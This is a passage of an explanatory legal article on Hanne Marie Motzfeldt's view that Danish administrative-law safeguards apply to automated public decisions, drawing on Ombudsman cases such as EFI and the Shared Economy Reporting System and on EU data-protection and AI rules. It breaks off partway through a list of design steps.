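# Hanne Marie Motzfeldt on applying Danish administrative law to automated decisions

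## Why does Motzfeldt hold that existing administrative law governs automated decisions?

Hanne Marie Motzfeldt is professor of administrative law and digitalisation at the University of Copenhagen. She studies how the ordinary rules of Danish public administration apply when software gathers the facts of a citizen's case, drafts the letter or takes the decision by itself. She holds that the rules stay in force unless Parliament has enacted something different, so an authority owes the citizen the same duties when a program does the work as it did when a case officer worked on paper.

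Motzfeldt has developed this position over about a decade, often with co-authors. "The Danish Principle of Administrative Law by Design" appeared in the journal *European Public Law* in 2017. In *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* (2018), she and Næsborg-Andersen traced how the doctrine had grown out of individual cases. A book with Azad Taheri Abkenar, *Digital Forvaltning*, followed in 2019. Her textbook with Jøren Ullits, Emilie Loiborg and Jens Kjellerup, *Fra forvaltningsjurist til udviklings- og driftsjurist* ("From administrative lawyer to development and operations lawyer"), reached its second edition in February 2024. According to the online law library Jurabibliotek, the textbook takes a "first-instance perspective", meaning that it deals with how an authority should arrange its work beforehand rather than whether a finished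 decision would survive review.

Motzfeldt disagrees with those who think that regulation cannot keep pace with technology. In *Udviklingsjurister er afgørende for it i det offentlige* (2023), she told the law firm Horten that regulation is growing, but in ways lawyers are not used to, and that they can no longer find all of it by looking up a statute.

### The Danish setting

Denmark has no administrative courts. A citizen who thinks an authority has broken the rules can turn to an appeal body inside the administration, to the ordinary courts or to the Parliamentary Ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), an official whom parliament elects to review public authorities. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, while a complaint to the Ombudsman is free. The Ombudsman's opinions are not binding, but authorities generally follow them, and lawyers read them as the main guide to how administrative law is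 developing. As a rough measure of the opinions' weight, Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen note that an influential handbook on administrative law cites more than 700 of them and fewer than 300 court rulings.

Danish administrative law is only partly set out in statutes. The Public Administration Act (forvaltningsloven), which Parliament passed in 1985 and which came into force in 1987, sets out citizens' procedural rights, and unwritten principles supplement it. In *An emerging new sub-discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, a lecture she gave in Italy, Motzfeldt (2024) says these unwritten principles allow the law to adapt to new technology case by case.

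Five safeguards recur throughout her work. The duty to investigate (officialprincippet, "the inquisitorial principle" in her English texts) requires an authority to ensure that it has sufficient and correct information before it decides a case. The right to be heard (partshøring) lets the citizen see and comment on certain adverse information before the decision. The duty to give reasons (begrundelse) requires the authority to state the rules, main considerations and essential facts behind its decision. Section 8 of the Act allows a party to have someone else act on their behalf. A public body also needs legal authority (hjemmel) for any action it takes towards citizens.

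### From electronic paper to decision-making systems

Danish authorities have used computers since the 1970s, though not always for work that involved these safeguards. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen divide the history into two generations. The first, which ran to the early 1990s, is known as "electronic paper". Databases replaced filing cabinets and electronic messages replaced letters, but a case still moved forward only when a human case officer acted on it.

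Second-generation systems process cases. In a decision-support system, the software does much of the preparation and a case officer should then review the output. For example, parents apply for day care through a mandatory self-service form, and the system can fetch their income from an official database and calculate what they must pay, including any sibling discount. A decision-making (or "decision-taking") system needs no case officer. Danish tax collection works largely this way. Software retrieves information from employers and banks, calculates the tax and withdraws it from people's salaries.

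Motzfeldt holds that the law applies to all of these systems, though a bad design can do more damage in some than in others. A clumsy filing system hinders a case officer, who may still reach the right result, whereas an error in a second-generation system often directly affects the substance of the decision. The two kinds of second-generation system, decision-support and decision-making, are less distinct than their names suggest. The article notes that a decision-support system's influence depends on how far people check its calculations. If nobody checks them, it arguably functions as a decision-making system.

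### The argument

Motzfeldt begins with technology neutrality, the position that administrative law applies equally to paper and digital administration unless a statute says otherwise. She finds it stated in several leading cases, and Danish authorities hold it too. The main message of Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges IT-løsninger* (2018), an overview of the office's own IT cases, is that the ordinary rules still apply when computers replace paper. Justitsministeriet's *Notat om forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges it-løsninger*, a note from the Ministry of Justice, describes the basic rules as technology-neutral and warns that authorities may forget them when they introduce new systems. A report by the municipality of Copenhagen (Københavns Kommune, 2024) takes the same position on the municipality's own digital tools, including those that use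 artificial intelligence. Still, the premise is more a shared default among lawyers than a written rule. The 2018 article calls it an underlying assumption and supports it with an Ombudsman text rather than a section of any act.

Two of the Ombudsman's older cases show how the default works. A pensioner in Gentofte believed that the municipality had calculated his pension on the wrong basis. The authorities replied that he had complained too late and had to bear the risk of any error, but they could not reconstruct the pension notices they had sent him. The Ombudsman placed the risk of the missing evidence on the authorities, and added that choosing an electronic medium does not entitle anyone to discard a document sooner than they could have discarded a paper version. In a 2008 case, the Ombudsman found that the National Board of Industrial Injuries had to sign its machine-printed letters,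 because a signature shows, among other things, who is responsible and that the letter is not a draft. A facsimile signature inserted by computer was sufficient. Neutrality therefore seems to mean that authorities must still fulfil a rule's purpose but have a fairly free choice of form.

Her other starting point is that the public body in charge of a task is responsible for organising its work to comply with the law, even if it buys the software from someone else. Folketingets Ombudsmand holds an authority responsible even if the standard product it chose turns out to be inadequate, or if no supplier sells one that meets the requirements. Motzfeldt connects this with much older norms that require the leaders of public bodies to supervise their organisations and make sure that instructions and workflows are sound.

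If both premises hold, an authority cannot excuse a breach by pointing to the design of its system. Motzfeldt reports that authorities have argued in various cases that their IT systems made compliance impossible, and that the supervisory bodies, above all the Ombudsman, rejected the argument. For example, two self-service systems, one for student grants and one for young people's travel discounts, gave applicants no technical means of using a representative, despite section 8 of the Public Administration Act. In 2012 the Ombudsman concluded that applicants who wanted a representative must be able to apply on paper, and that the authorities must tell them so clearly. It later emerged that applicants had not been able to use a representative on paper either, and in 2016 the Ombudsman criticised the authorities for taking so long to fix this.

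Motzfeldt then turns from individual decisions to the system that makes them. A programming mistake recurs in every case where the same conditions occur, while a case officer's mistake may affect only one, so correcting decisions one at a time is a poor remedy. The authority must therefore map the applicable rules before it builds or buys a system (the good administration impact assessment) and build compliance into the system itself (administrative law by design).

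Motzfeldt bases an authority's duties to map, test and monitor in advance on good administrative practice. She needs this additional source because these duties do not follow from neutrality and responsibility as directly as the rule that bad software is no defence. A legal order could hold authorities strictly to account for every wrong decision and still leave them free to choose how to avoid making any.

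### How good practice becomes law

Good administrative practice (god forvaltningsskik) consists of norms of proper conduct that the Ombudsman applies when reviewing authorities. These norms are not binding in themselves, but Motzfeldt describes them as an "incubator" for binding rules because norms that began as good practice have repeatedly become law. One of these norms is that an authority should set up an organisation and workflows that support lawful administration. When an authority relies on software, this norm also covers how it chooses, designs and supervises that software.

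Motzfeldt cites the 1970s as a precedent. As the Danish welfare state was taking its modern form, the Ombudsman and legal scholars developed much of the law that Parliament later codified in the Public Administration Act. In *Towards a Legislative Reform in Denmark?* (2019), she makes the comparison with a longer period, from the 1950s to the 1980s.

The history of the right to be heard supports her view fairly well. In Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Annual Report 2003* (2004), Jens Olsen traces how the Ombudsman's wording on this right changed. In 1977 the Ombudsman thought it "most in keeping with good administrative practice" to tell applicants and complainants about important facts that the authority had received without their knowledge. By 1982 the Ombudsman no longer referred to good practice and said that the law required authorities to hear the party in some cases. In 1986 the Ombudsman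 took the view that the hearing rules in the new Act essentially codified a principle that lawyers already accepted.

Olsen calls that last view "possibly debatable", and the doubt matters for Motzfeldt's analogy. If hearing the citizen was already a legal duty before 1985, then the Ombudsman's practice was enough to create it, and could also create duties about IT systems. If the duty became binding only when Parliament enacted it, the digital principles may also need legislation before they are binding. Motzfeldt leaves both possibilities open, writing that the pattern in the cases has developed into binding principles or is close to doing so.

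Motzfeldt is more cautious about a possible influence from EU technology law. Article 24 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls personal data to take suitable technical and organisational measures against unlawful processing, and she reads it as requiring a risk analysis beforehand and continuing supervision afterwards. She finds the resemblance to the Danish principles obvious, but she knows of no recent legal source that applies EU technology law by analogy in Danish administrative law, so she suggests only a hidden spillover. The Ombudsman laid down the mapping requirement in 2014, two years before the EU adopted the GDPR, so the regulation is more likely to have influenced the duties to test and monitor, which the Ombudsman added in 2022.

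Scholars contributed to the development in the 1970s, and Motzfeldt thinks the same is happening again. She notes that two Ombudsman reports from 2022 cite the conclusion she and Abkenar reached in 2019, that administrative law by design is a new principle of Danish administrative law. The Ombudsman at the time, Niels Fenger, was a former professor at her faculty. Her scholarship is therefore partly a source of the doctrine it describes, which is neither improper nor new in Danish administrative law. The 2022 reports show that the Ombudsman accepts her reading, but the opinions from before she began publishing on the principle are better independent evidence for it.

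### Gøtze's objection

*Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (Michael Gøtze, 2024) argues that technology neutrality no longer describes what is happening in Denmark. Gøtze, who works at the same law faculty as Motzfeldt, takes the doctrine mainly from the Ombudsman and does not cite her, but the criticism also applies to her first premise. It rests on two developments in legislation.

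Under a political agreement of January 2018, new laws should be "digital-ready", which means that ministries draft them with digital administration in mind. Ministries must consult the Agency for Digital Government before introducing a bill, and the drafting principles favour objective criteria where a case does not call for professional judgement. Gøtze accepts that the principles of administrative law remain the same within their scope, but the legislation they apply to is moving towards closed categories that leave less room for a citizen's individual circumstances.

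The other is property tax. In September 2023 the Property Assessment Agency began issuing preliminary valuations generated by digital models, in a system that covers about 2.3 million property owners. Many of the valuations were clearly wrong. They could raise an owner's tax, but the legislation gave owners no right of appeal until they received the final valuation. Gøtze says Parliament removed a safeguard here to suit an automated system.

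Motzfeldt's 2018 article and 2024 lecture both appeared before Gøtze's, so any answer drawn from them is a reconstruction. Her main answer on property tax would be that neutrality holds unless legislation clearly states otherwise, as it did in this case. Parliament had made such an exception before, in 2013, when it added section 32 b to the Public Administration Act. That section codifies the signature requirement but exempts documents produced by automated processing. Neutrality can remain the default despite such exceptions, though each one narrows what it covers.

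Digital-ready legislation is harder to deal with, because such an act can make the safeguards less useful without mentioning them. Suppose a benefit used to depend on a case officer's assessment of need and now depends on age and registered income. The right to be heard still applies, but the citizen has much less to say that could change the result. Motzfeldt could reply that this is Parliament's choice, since on her account administrative law exists to carry out the legislator's will. That would defend her claim, which is only that the same rules apply, but not the stronger claim Gøtze finds in the doctrine, that digitisation leaves citizens no worse off. The Ombudsman, who has driven nearly every other development in her account, could do little about such an act, because the content of legislation is outside the office's remit.

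## What do the duties to investigate, to hear the citizen and to give reasons require when software supplies the facts?

A decision about a citizen's benefit can rest on an income figure that no official has looked at. A company reports the figure, a register stores it, and a program at another authority uses it to calculate the payment. The authority that makes the decision still has a duty to investigate. Motzfeldt sees a growing problem in how Danish authorities use data from shared databases. They use it in fully or partly automated decisions without systematically checking it first, and some of it is wrong.

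### Who must catch a wrong figure?

The Ombudsman took up this problem in a case about the sharing economy. In December 2018 Parliament introduced more generous tax-free allowances for people who let out a home, car or boat, on condition that a third party reports the income. The tax authorities built the Shared Economy Reporting System (Deleøkonomisk Indberetningsløsning) to receive the reports and began using it in early 2021. Danish letting platforms must report through it, and foreign ones may. A person letting out a flat first gets an identification code from the tax authorities, which the platform uses to report the year's gross rent.

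The system forwards the reports to the eIncome register (indkomstregisteret), a public database of income information. The tax authorities use the register for annual tax statements, and other authorities use it to decide on cash assistance, pensions and housing benefit. Motzfeldt writes that the register connects the reporting system with more than 150 other public bodies, while the tax minister's reply to a parliamentary question put the number at about 150, including private bodies (Bødskov and Søberg 2021, *endeligt svar på spørgsmål 269*). These bodies immediately use new data in automated processes, most of which end in a payment, so one wrong report can affect several decisions.

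Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Udviklingen af it-systemet Deleøkonomisk Indberetningsløsning* (2022) examines how the Development and Simplification Agency, which built the system, prepared for the requirements of administrative law. In a memo that went through the requirements one by one, the agency wrote that the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons were not relevant because the system makes no decisions.

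The Ombudsman accepted that the system takes no decisions, but did not accept that this made the requirements irrelevant. Two platforms might report conflicting figures for the same flat, or a platform might tell the tax authorities that it has reported the wrong amount, and an official might write a note about it. In either case, a later authority might have to hear the landlord, which it can only do if it learns of the doubt. The Ombudsman therefore said that an authority building such a system must consider the whole chain of systems it will join. It should assess, for example by talking to the other authorities, where in the chain the duty to investigate and the right to be heard will be met, and which authority will be responsible.

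The case also shows that facts can be missing as well as wrong. Late in the project, the agency discovered that the tax authorities lacked information they needed to divide the allowance correctly among tenants and members of housing cooperatives who let out their homes. The authorities could not enter all the reported income on the tax statements in advance, and Parliament had to clarify the rule in November 2021. The Ombudsman thought the agency might have found the problem sooner if it had paid more attention to what was needed for the tax statement. He most harshly criticised the agency for launching the system knowing that it did not support the right to use a representative, which he called very regrettable.

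However, he did not test the system and said he had no basis for concluding that actual problems had arisen. In October 2022 the tax administration promised to map the systems that exchange data with any new system. He closed the case that December, noting that the promise seemed to be mainly about what the other systems could do and that he assumed the new system's own role would also be considered.

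Motzfeldt reads the opinion as a reaction to a lack of control over the data that platforms supply. She thinks it challenges authorities to identify and counteract the risk of incorrect data, so that as little as possible gets through, though it does not require a check at any particular stage. This goes somewhat further than the opinion, under which authorities should settle who is responsible and which mentions wrong figures only as a possibility. Her conclusion is still reasonable, because there would be little point in making an authority responsible for correct information if it never had to look for errors.

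In an invented example, Mette receives housing benefit and rents out her flat through a platform for 8,000 kroner, but the platform reports 80,000. The reporting system accepts the figure, the register passes it on, and a program at Udbetaling Danmark, the central authority for social benefits, cuts her benefit from the following month.

The duty to investigate should be the first safeguard against this error. The tax authorities are probably best placed to check the figure when the report arrives, because a correction then protects everyone who uses it later. They could compare it with other reports on the same flat, or ask the platform to confirm unusual amounts. But Udbetaling Danmark makes the decision and remains responsible for getting the facts right. If it has an agreement that the tax authorities check the reports, it has some reason to rely on them. Without one, it is hard to see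 how a program that cuts benefits based on unchecked figures can satisfy the duty. The Ombudsman's opinion does not settle where the check should take place, but the Ombudsman does expect the authorities to decide.

Mette might also spot the mistake on her tax statement. Bødskov and Søberg explain that income from letting holiday homes appears there in a field the citizen can correct. If her flat were treated the same way and the self-service system accepted her correction, she could put her tax right, though her benefit might already have fallen. In a case about that system, the Tax Agency told the Ombudsman that it would insist on a thorough legal assessment before restricting what citizens can enter (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Brev til Skattestyrelsen*, 2022).

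### What the Public Administration Act requires

If nobody has caught the error, the right to be heard is the last safeguard before Mette loses money. Section 19 of the Public Administration Act requires an authority to hear a party before it decides a case if it holds certain information about the facts, or external professional assessments, that the party cannot be presumed to know the authority has. The duty applies only if the material is unfavourable to the party and of significant importance to the decision, and the Act makes exceptions.

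Mette's case seems to meet these conditions. The figure is unfavourable and decisive, and she has no reason to think Udbetaling Danmark believes she earned 80,000 kroner. A letter stating the amount and giving her time to reply would probably reveal the mistake. A letter saying only that the authority had received "new income information" would not, because she knows she earned some rent and might see nothing to object to.

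The duty to give reasons applies once the authority has decided. Under section 22, a written decision must include reasons unless it fully grants what the party asked for. Section 23 allows someone who has received an oral decision to ask for written reasons. Under section 24, the reasons must state the authority's main considerations where it has exercised discretion and, where necessary, briefly set out the essential facts. In Mette's case, those facts should include the rental income. She could then complain, but she would get the reasons only with the decision itself.

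Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev (2023), in *Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige*, explain that an authority must give fuller reasons when a decision is complex, intrusive or based on disputed facts. A reference to "an overall assessment" is never enough. The authority must also answer the party's objections, including an objection that a system-generated assessment is wrong.

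A misreported rent is easy to explain because someone can check the number, but software can also supply a judgement, such as how likely a person is to remain unemployed. The word "external" in section 19 may cause difficulty for such judgements. One could argue that a professional assessment produced by an authority's own program is internal, so the authority need not send it to the citizen for comment. But one could also argue that the output becomes part of the factual basis of the case, whatever produced it.

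### Motzfeldt's argument from EU law

Motzfeldt takes the second position, but bases it on EU law. In 2024, she and Anna Murphy Høgenhaug, a researcher at Aalborg University, analysed the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The article is addressed to the EU's own institutions, but the EU Court has held that it reflects a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. The argument therefore matters less for decisions made purely under Danish rules, where the Public Administration Act remains the main source.

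In *Citizens’ Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration*, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt distinguish software that produces facts from software that interprets and applies the law. They deal only with the first, and divide AI-generated facts into three kinds.

The simplest case is software that supplies verifiable information. For example, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency is developing a system that uses ships' tracking signals to recognise when a vessel is mining sand from the seabed and to estimate how much it has taken. The agency plans to use the results to monitor permits and send invoices.

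Professional assessments involve more judgement. Another of the agency's systems classifies habitats from satellite and drone images, and the classification can affect the terms of a farming permit or lead to an injunction.

There is no sharp line between these and expert estimates, which are common in welfare services. Employment services, for example, have experimented with AI that assesses a person's risk of long-term unemployment and suggests measures or jobs. Fraud detection falls between an assessment and an estimate. Authorities mostly use it to decide whom to investigate, but some European administrations have tested AI that makes a preliminary assessment of the evidence.

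Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt argue that citizens should be able to comment on both the input and the output in all these cases. They base this on the two purposes the EU Court gives for the right to be heard, which are to establish the facts as accurately as possible and to protect the person concerned. A shipping company that cannot see the tracking data, or the estimate made from it, cannot correct either. In their view, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced the facts, as long as the facts form part of the basis for the decision. They accept exceptions for information that the citizen has no right to see. They consider it "highly likely" that the Court will agree.

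They are more cautious about explanations, predicting that the Court "may" require an explanation to cover at least the types of personal data processed, the system's output, how the system works and the criteria it applies. The explanation should also give the most decisive legal considerations, potential counterarguments and the available remedies.

Much of this list depends on *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment about the automated screening of air passengers. The Court said that people must be able to understand how the assessment criteria and the programs applying them work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The judgment mainly concerned other articles of the Charter, so Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt have to assume that the Court will apply the same reasoning to Article 41. They think it will because the Court tends to read the Charter as a whole. The American scholars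 Coglianese and Lehr would also give citizens information about an algorithm's design, the weight of its variables and the degree of human involvement. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt do not adopt these recommendations, on the ground that they have no basis in the sources the Court normally uses.

The proposed minimum may not give Mette enough information to find the error. From an explanation listing the *types* of data, she would learn that the program had used her rental income, but not necessarily that the amount was 80,000 kroner, which she needs to know. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt's broader claim that the right to be heard must include a chance to comment on the input itself would help her more. So would section 24 of the Danish Act, if the authority states the essential facts properly.

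### Does the AI Act give citizens a right to an explanation?

Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt also consider the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that places the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to design such systems so that deployers, the organisations using them, can interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. This could help a public authority give better reasons, since it cannot explain an output it does not understand. But the article places these duties on the provider and gives the citizen no claim against anyone.

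From this, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt conclude that the AI Act "does not confer individual rights to citizens". That is correct for Article 13 but not for the whole Act, and they do not discuss Article 86. The adopted text, the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

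The right in Article 86 covers explanations of decisions already taken, so it cannot replace a hearing beforehand. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide a corresponding right, as Sønderborg and Bredkjær (2026) point out in their master's thesis in law, *Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22*. They find such a right in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

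The EU Court interpreted that provision in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers. The judgment is about the GDPR and does not confirm Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt's prediction about Article 41, but it makes the prediction more plausible because the Court required much the same explanation of how a system works and what it bases its result on.

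For Mette, the GDPR is likely to be more useful than the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that *infers* how to produce its output, and a program that calculates housing benefit from a fixed formula probably does not do that. The GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions apply whether or not AI is involved. The AI Act is likely to be more useful when AI produces a score and a case officer makes a genuine decision with its help. The GDPR's rules may then not apply, which makes it more likely that Article 86 of the AI Act does.

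The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 13 is among the postponed rules. The timeline gives no separate date for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right in Article 86 depends on a category of systems whose own rules are not yet in effect, so an authority might dispute a request made before December 2027.

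### What happened when case officers used Asta

All these rules assume that someone at the authority can explain what the software produced. Næsborg-Andersen and her colleagues examined that assumption by looking at Asta, a profiling tool that several Danish jobcentres tried before it was dropped for lack of legal authority. Asta compared 50 pieces of information about a newly unemployed person with historical data and marked the person green, yellow or red by their risk of long-term unemployment. Case officers could accept the result or override it with a note.

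The article reuses interviews and observations from a 2022 report by another research team, which held 16 interviews with four case officers and observed their work for ten hours, all at the jobcentre in Lyngby-Taarbæk. The sample is too small to estimate how officers elsewhere behave, but it gives a fairly detailed picture of how these four dealt with the tool.

Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues were interested in automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves, but found no examples of it. The officers distrusted Asta, and some did not use its results at all. One said that Asta marked about 250 of every 300 newly unemployed people yellow, which gave her no useful information. The officers also thought some of the variables were irrelevant or misleading. For instance, Asta took account of whether people had updated their online CVs, even though the jobcentre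 had not yet told them to.

This is weak evidence against automation bias. Asta was still being tested and was not yet part of the officers' daily work, which the authors suggest may explain why nobody relied on it too much. The officers also rejected its scores without careful checking. They rarely looked into how the variables had been weighted, even when they disagreed with the result, and one said there was no time to go through 50 of them. The authors think the officers may have had a bias of their own, since they judged Asta partly by whether it produced the mix of cases they were used to. Officers reviewing scores can therefore dismiss a correct warning as well as accept a false one.

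The findings on the duty to give reasons are firmer. Strictly speaking, the officers did not have to give reasons for the score, because it only guided how the case would proceed and did not determine anyone's legal position. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues compare it with a decision to hold a hearing, which also needs no reasons. But they conclude that if the jobcentre had used the score in an actual decision, the officers could not have met the duty. The officers knew most of the variables that could affect a score, but not which ones had affected it in a particular case. Telling a jobseeker that Asta's score was part of an overall assessment would not have been enough.

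The authors want the case officer to be able to justify the output. That may require information about some of the variables, but they do not demand that an authority disclose every variable or the type of algorithm. This is less than Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt's list, which includes how the system functions. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues cite Olsen and others, who argued in 2019 that the duty to give reasons should not be stricter for an algorithm than for a human case officer. Asta would have fallen short even by that standard, because a case officer who had assessed the jobseeker personally would have had to name the main considerations, and nobody at the jobcentre could do that for the score.

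## What must an authority do when it designs, documents and runs a system?

Only the people who specified and built Asta could have made its scores explainable. Administrative law by design, the principle of building compliance into the system, addresses this kind of problem. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen compare it with value-sensitive design, in which designers consider human values from the start instead of correcting the finished product. They apply the principle to both the code and the work routines around it, from the system's development to its replacement.

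### Unsearchable files and missing representatives

Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen trace the principle to two filing systems. In 2003 the Ombudsman decided to investigate how the police dealt with people who asked to postpone a fine, pay it in instalments or have it cancelled. The police could not find the cases he asked for, because officials normally searched their systems by the name of the person concerned, and he eventually examined 75 other cases. In a 2005 letter, reproduced in Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014), he writes that the police had broken several basic rules, including those on taking notes and telling people how to complain. The files also held too little information for him to check whether the police had heard the citizens, investigated properly or had legal authority for what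 they did.

The University of Copenhagen used the other system for student-grant cases. Staff could search it only by a student's national identification number, so they could call up everything about one student but could not search for earlier decisions on the same subject or under the same provision. In 2006 the Ombudsman doubted that the university could maintain a uniform practice this way. He reasoned that an authority cannot treat people equally unless its staff know, or can find out, how it decided earlier cases. Suppose one student receives extra months of grant because of an illness, and another with the same illness applies a year later. If the case officer cannot find the first decision, the second student may get a different answer without anyone noticing.

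The Ombudsman thus derived the requirement for a search function from the principle of equality, without any rule about software. Parliament has since enacted a similar duty in section 1(2) of the Access to Public Administration Files Act of 2013, which obliges authorities to consider openness when they choose, set up or develop IT systems. Motzfeldt thinks provisions of this kind codify what the Ombudsman had already developed. Because the section covers only openness, the broader principle still depends on the Ombudsman's opinions and Motzfeldt's reading of them.

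Self-service systems are a simpler case, because the Public Administration Act already gives citizens the right to a representative. Between 2012 and 2015 Parliament passed four acts that made digital self-service mandatory in much of the administration, from day care and tax to divorce, sick leave and some family reunification cases. Citizens can apply for an exemption, for example because of a severe disability. For everyone else, a system without a power-of-attorney function blocks the ordinary way to have a relative or adviser act for them. Motzfeldt concludes from the Ombudsman's cases on student grants, travel discounts and the Shared Economy Reporting System that an authority must either build in such a function or offer another channel. In 2024 she still counted failure to do so among the most frequent problems, although checking a draft design against the Act should reveal the requirement.

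### EFI, the debt-collection system

These scattered criticisms became a procedure through the case of Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem ("one common collection system"), or EFI. In February 2005 the Danish government proposed that a single authority collect public debts and that one IT system, due in the first half of 2007, replace ten.

SKAT, then the Danish tax authority, described the planned system, EFI, to the Ombudsman in 2008. A public creditor would send EFI a claim with the amount, the type of debt and the person liable. EFI would then score the debtor every day, probably using information such as bank deposits, cars, property, income and dependants. The score would determine how the case proceeded, for example towards a payment arrangement. EFI would support case officers in some steps and run without them in others. According to Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, the system was meant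 to automate almost all the work of deducting debts from people's wages, which the authorities can do without the debtor's consent.

On 10 May 2005, before SKAT had written a specification, the Ombudsman asked the Ministry of Taxation how it would make sure that the system met the requirements of administrative law. He explained that authorities developing IT systems often seemed unaware of these requirements, quite possibly because nobody with the relevant legal knowledge took part. The ministry promised a full answer once the work was further along. After he sent a reminder in December 2007, SKAT supplied a list of the topics it had worked on, including the right to be heard, reasons and representation. It wrote that it could not yet explain how the system would meet each requirement, because it would settle that with the supplier in the design phase. The Ombudsman received an adequate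 description almost nine years after his first letter, when parts of EFI had already been running since September 2013.

In his opinion of 29 August 2014, the Ombudsman called this delay unsatisfactory. He found it very regrettable that, by the ministry's own account, nobody seemed to have documented EFI's compliance during development. SKAT had been able to name the relevant rules since 2008 but could not show what it had done to comply with them.

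Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen write that EFI violated the debt-recovery legislation, the Data Protection Act and basic requirements such as the right to be heard. They cite the 2014 investigation as showing that faulty programming had led to incorrect decisions. The Ombudsman was more cautious. He said that he could determine only in individual cases whether EFI applied the rules correctly, and that he had no immediate basis for disputing the ministry's assurance that EFI would apply them correctly once fully implemented.

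Stronger evidence came a year later from Kammeradvokaten, the law firm that serves as the government's legal adviser. Its *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter, Lønindeholdelse, Tvungne Betalingsordninger, og Betalingsevneberegning Budget* (2015) is a legal analysis of the parts of EFI that handled wage withholding, compulsory payment arrangements and the calculation of what a debtor could afford. Some of the errors the lawyers identified affected this last calculation, on which the size of a deduction may depend. In a passage that Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen quote, the lawyers also found that reliable documentation of how EFI worked was either missing or only sporadically updated. SKAT therefore lacked a full picture of the decisions the system was making. If so, the ministry lacked the information to support the assurance it gave in 2014.

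In October 2015 the ministry told the Ombudsman that it had decided to stop all automatic collection through EFI and the connected system DMI and to begin closing them down. Eight years later the debt agency was still doing a large clean-up of data errors, some left by EFI, as Folketingets Ombudsmand (2023) noted in a case about voluntary repayments.

### The procedure, step by step

The Ombudsman used the EFI opinion to set out what a sound development process "presupposes". Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen use their own term, good administration impact assessment, for the mapping he described, and they consider it an outright requirement, which is firmer than his wording. The authorities did take up his demands. In a parallel case with the Ministry of Finance, published as Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav ved indførelse af nye offentlige IT-systemer* (2014),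 the Agency for Digital Government and the Ministry of Justice agreed that authorities needed broad guidance. Under the agency's 2018 guidance on digital-ready legislation, authorities are to map the rules and processes from the start.

The Ombudsman repeated and extended the list on 20 June 2022, in his opinion on the Shared Economy Reporting System (case 2022-11) and in *Opgradering af Skatteforvaltningens ESDH-system* (case 2022-12), about the tax administration's electronic case files. Motzfeldt's 2024 lecture seems to misnumber these cases as 2023-11 and 2023-12 in a footnote, and to misdate the requirement of legal expertise to 2024 instead of 2014.

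Together the sources give seven steps. Suppose a municipality wants a new system to calculate what parents pay for day care. The Ombudsman criticised the lack of documentation in EFI but did not prescribe a form for it, so the records suggested here are inferred from what SKAT was missing.

1. Map the types of case and the processes that the system will cover. The Ombudsman asked for this in 2014. The municipality would include new applications, sibling discounts, changes of income and parents who separate. It should end up with a catalogue of case types and a diagram of how each one proceeds.

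2. Map the procedural and substantive rules for each type of case. This also dates from 2014. In 2022 the Ombudsman added that the authority should consider whether the rules themselves need changing to suit automation. A table could link every stage of a case to its rules, showing for instance when the municipality must hear the parents before it raises their payment.

3. Design the system to follow those rules in every course a case may take, and describe before launch how it will do so. The Ombudsman called for great care over the design. The duty to have the description ready before launch is Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen's reading of his criticism that SKAT's came too late. The description should show, for example, where the program waits for the parents' comments.

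4. Make legal expertise available in every important phase. In 2014 the Ombudsman named specification, design and testing as examples, and wrote that such expertise would as a rule be absolutely necessary. The project should keep the lawyers' questions together with the answers and any change that followed.

5. Map the systems that will be connected to the new one. This is Motzfeldt's reading of the Ombudsman's 2022 opinion on the Shared Economy Reporting System, which speaks of considering the other systems and not of mapping them. The day-care system would fetch incomes from a register, so the municipality needs a diagram of the data flow that names who is responsible for checking the figures.

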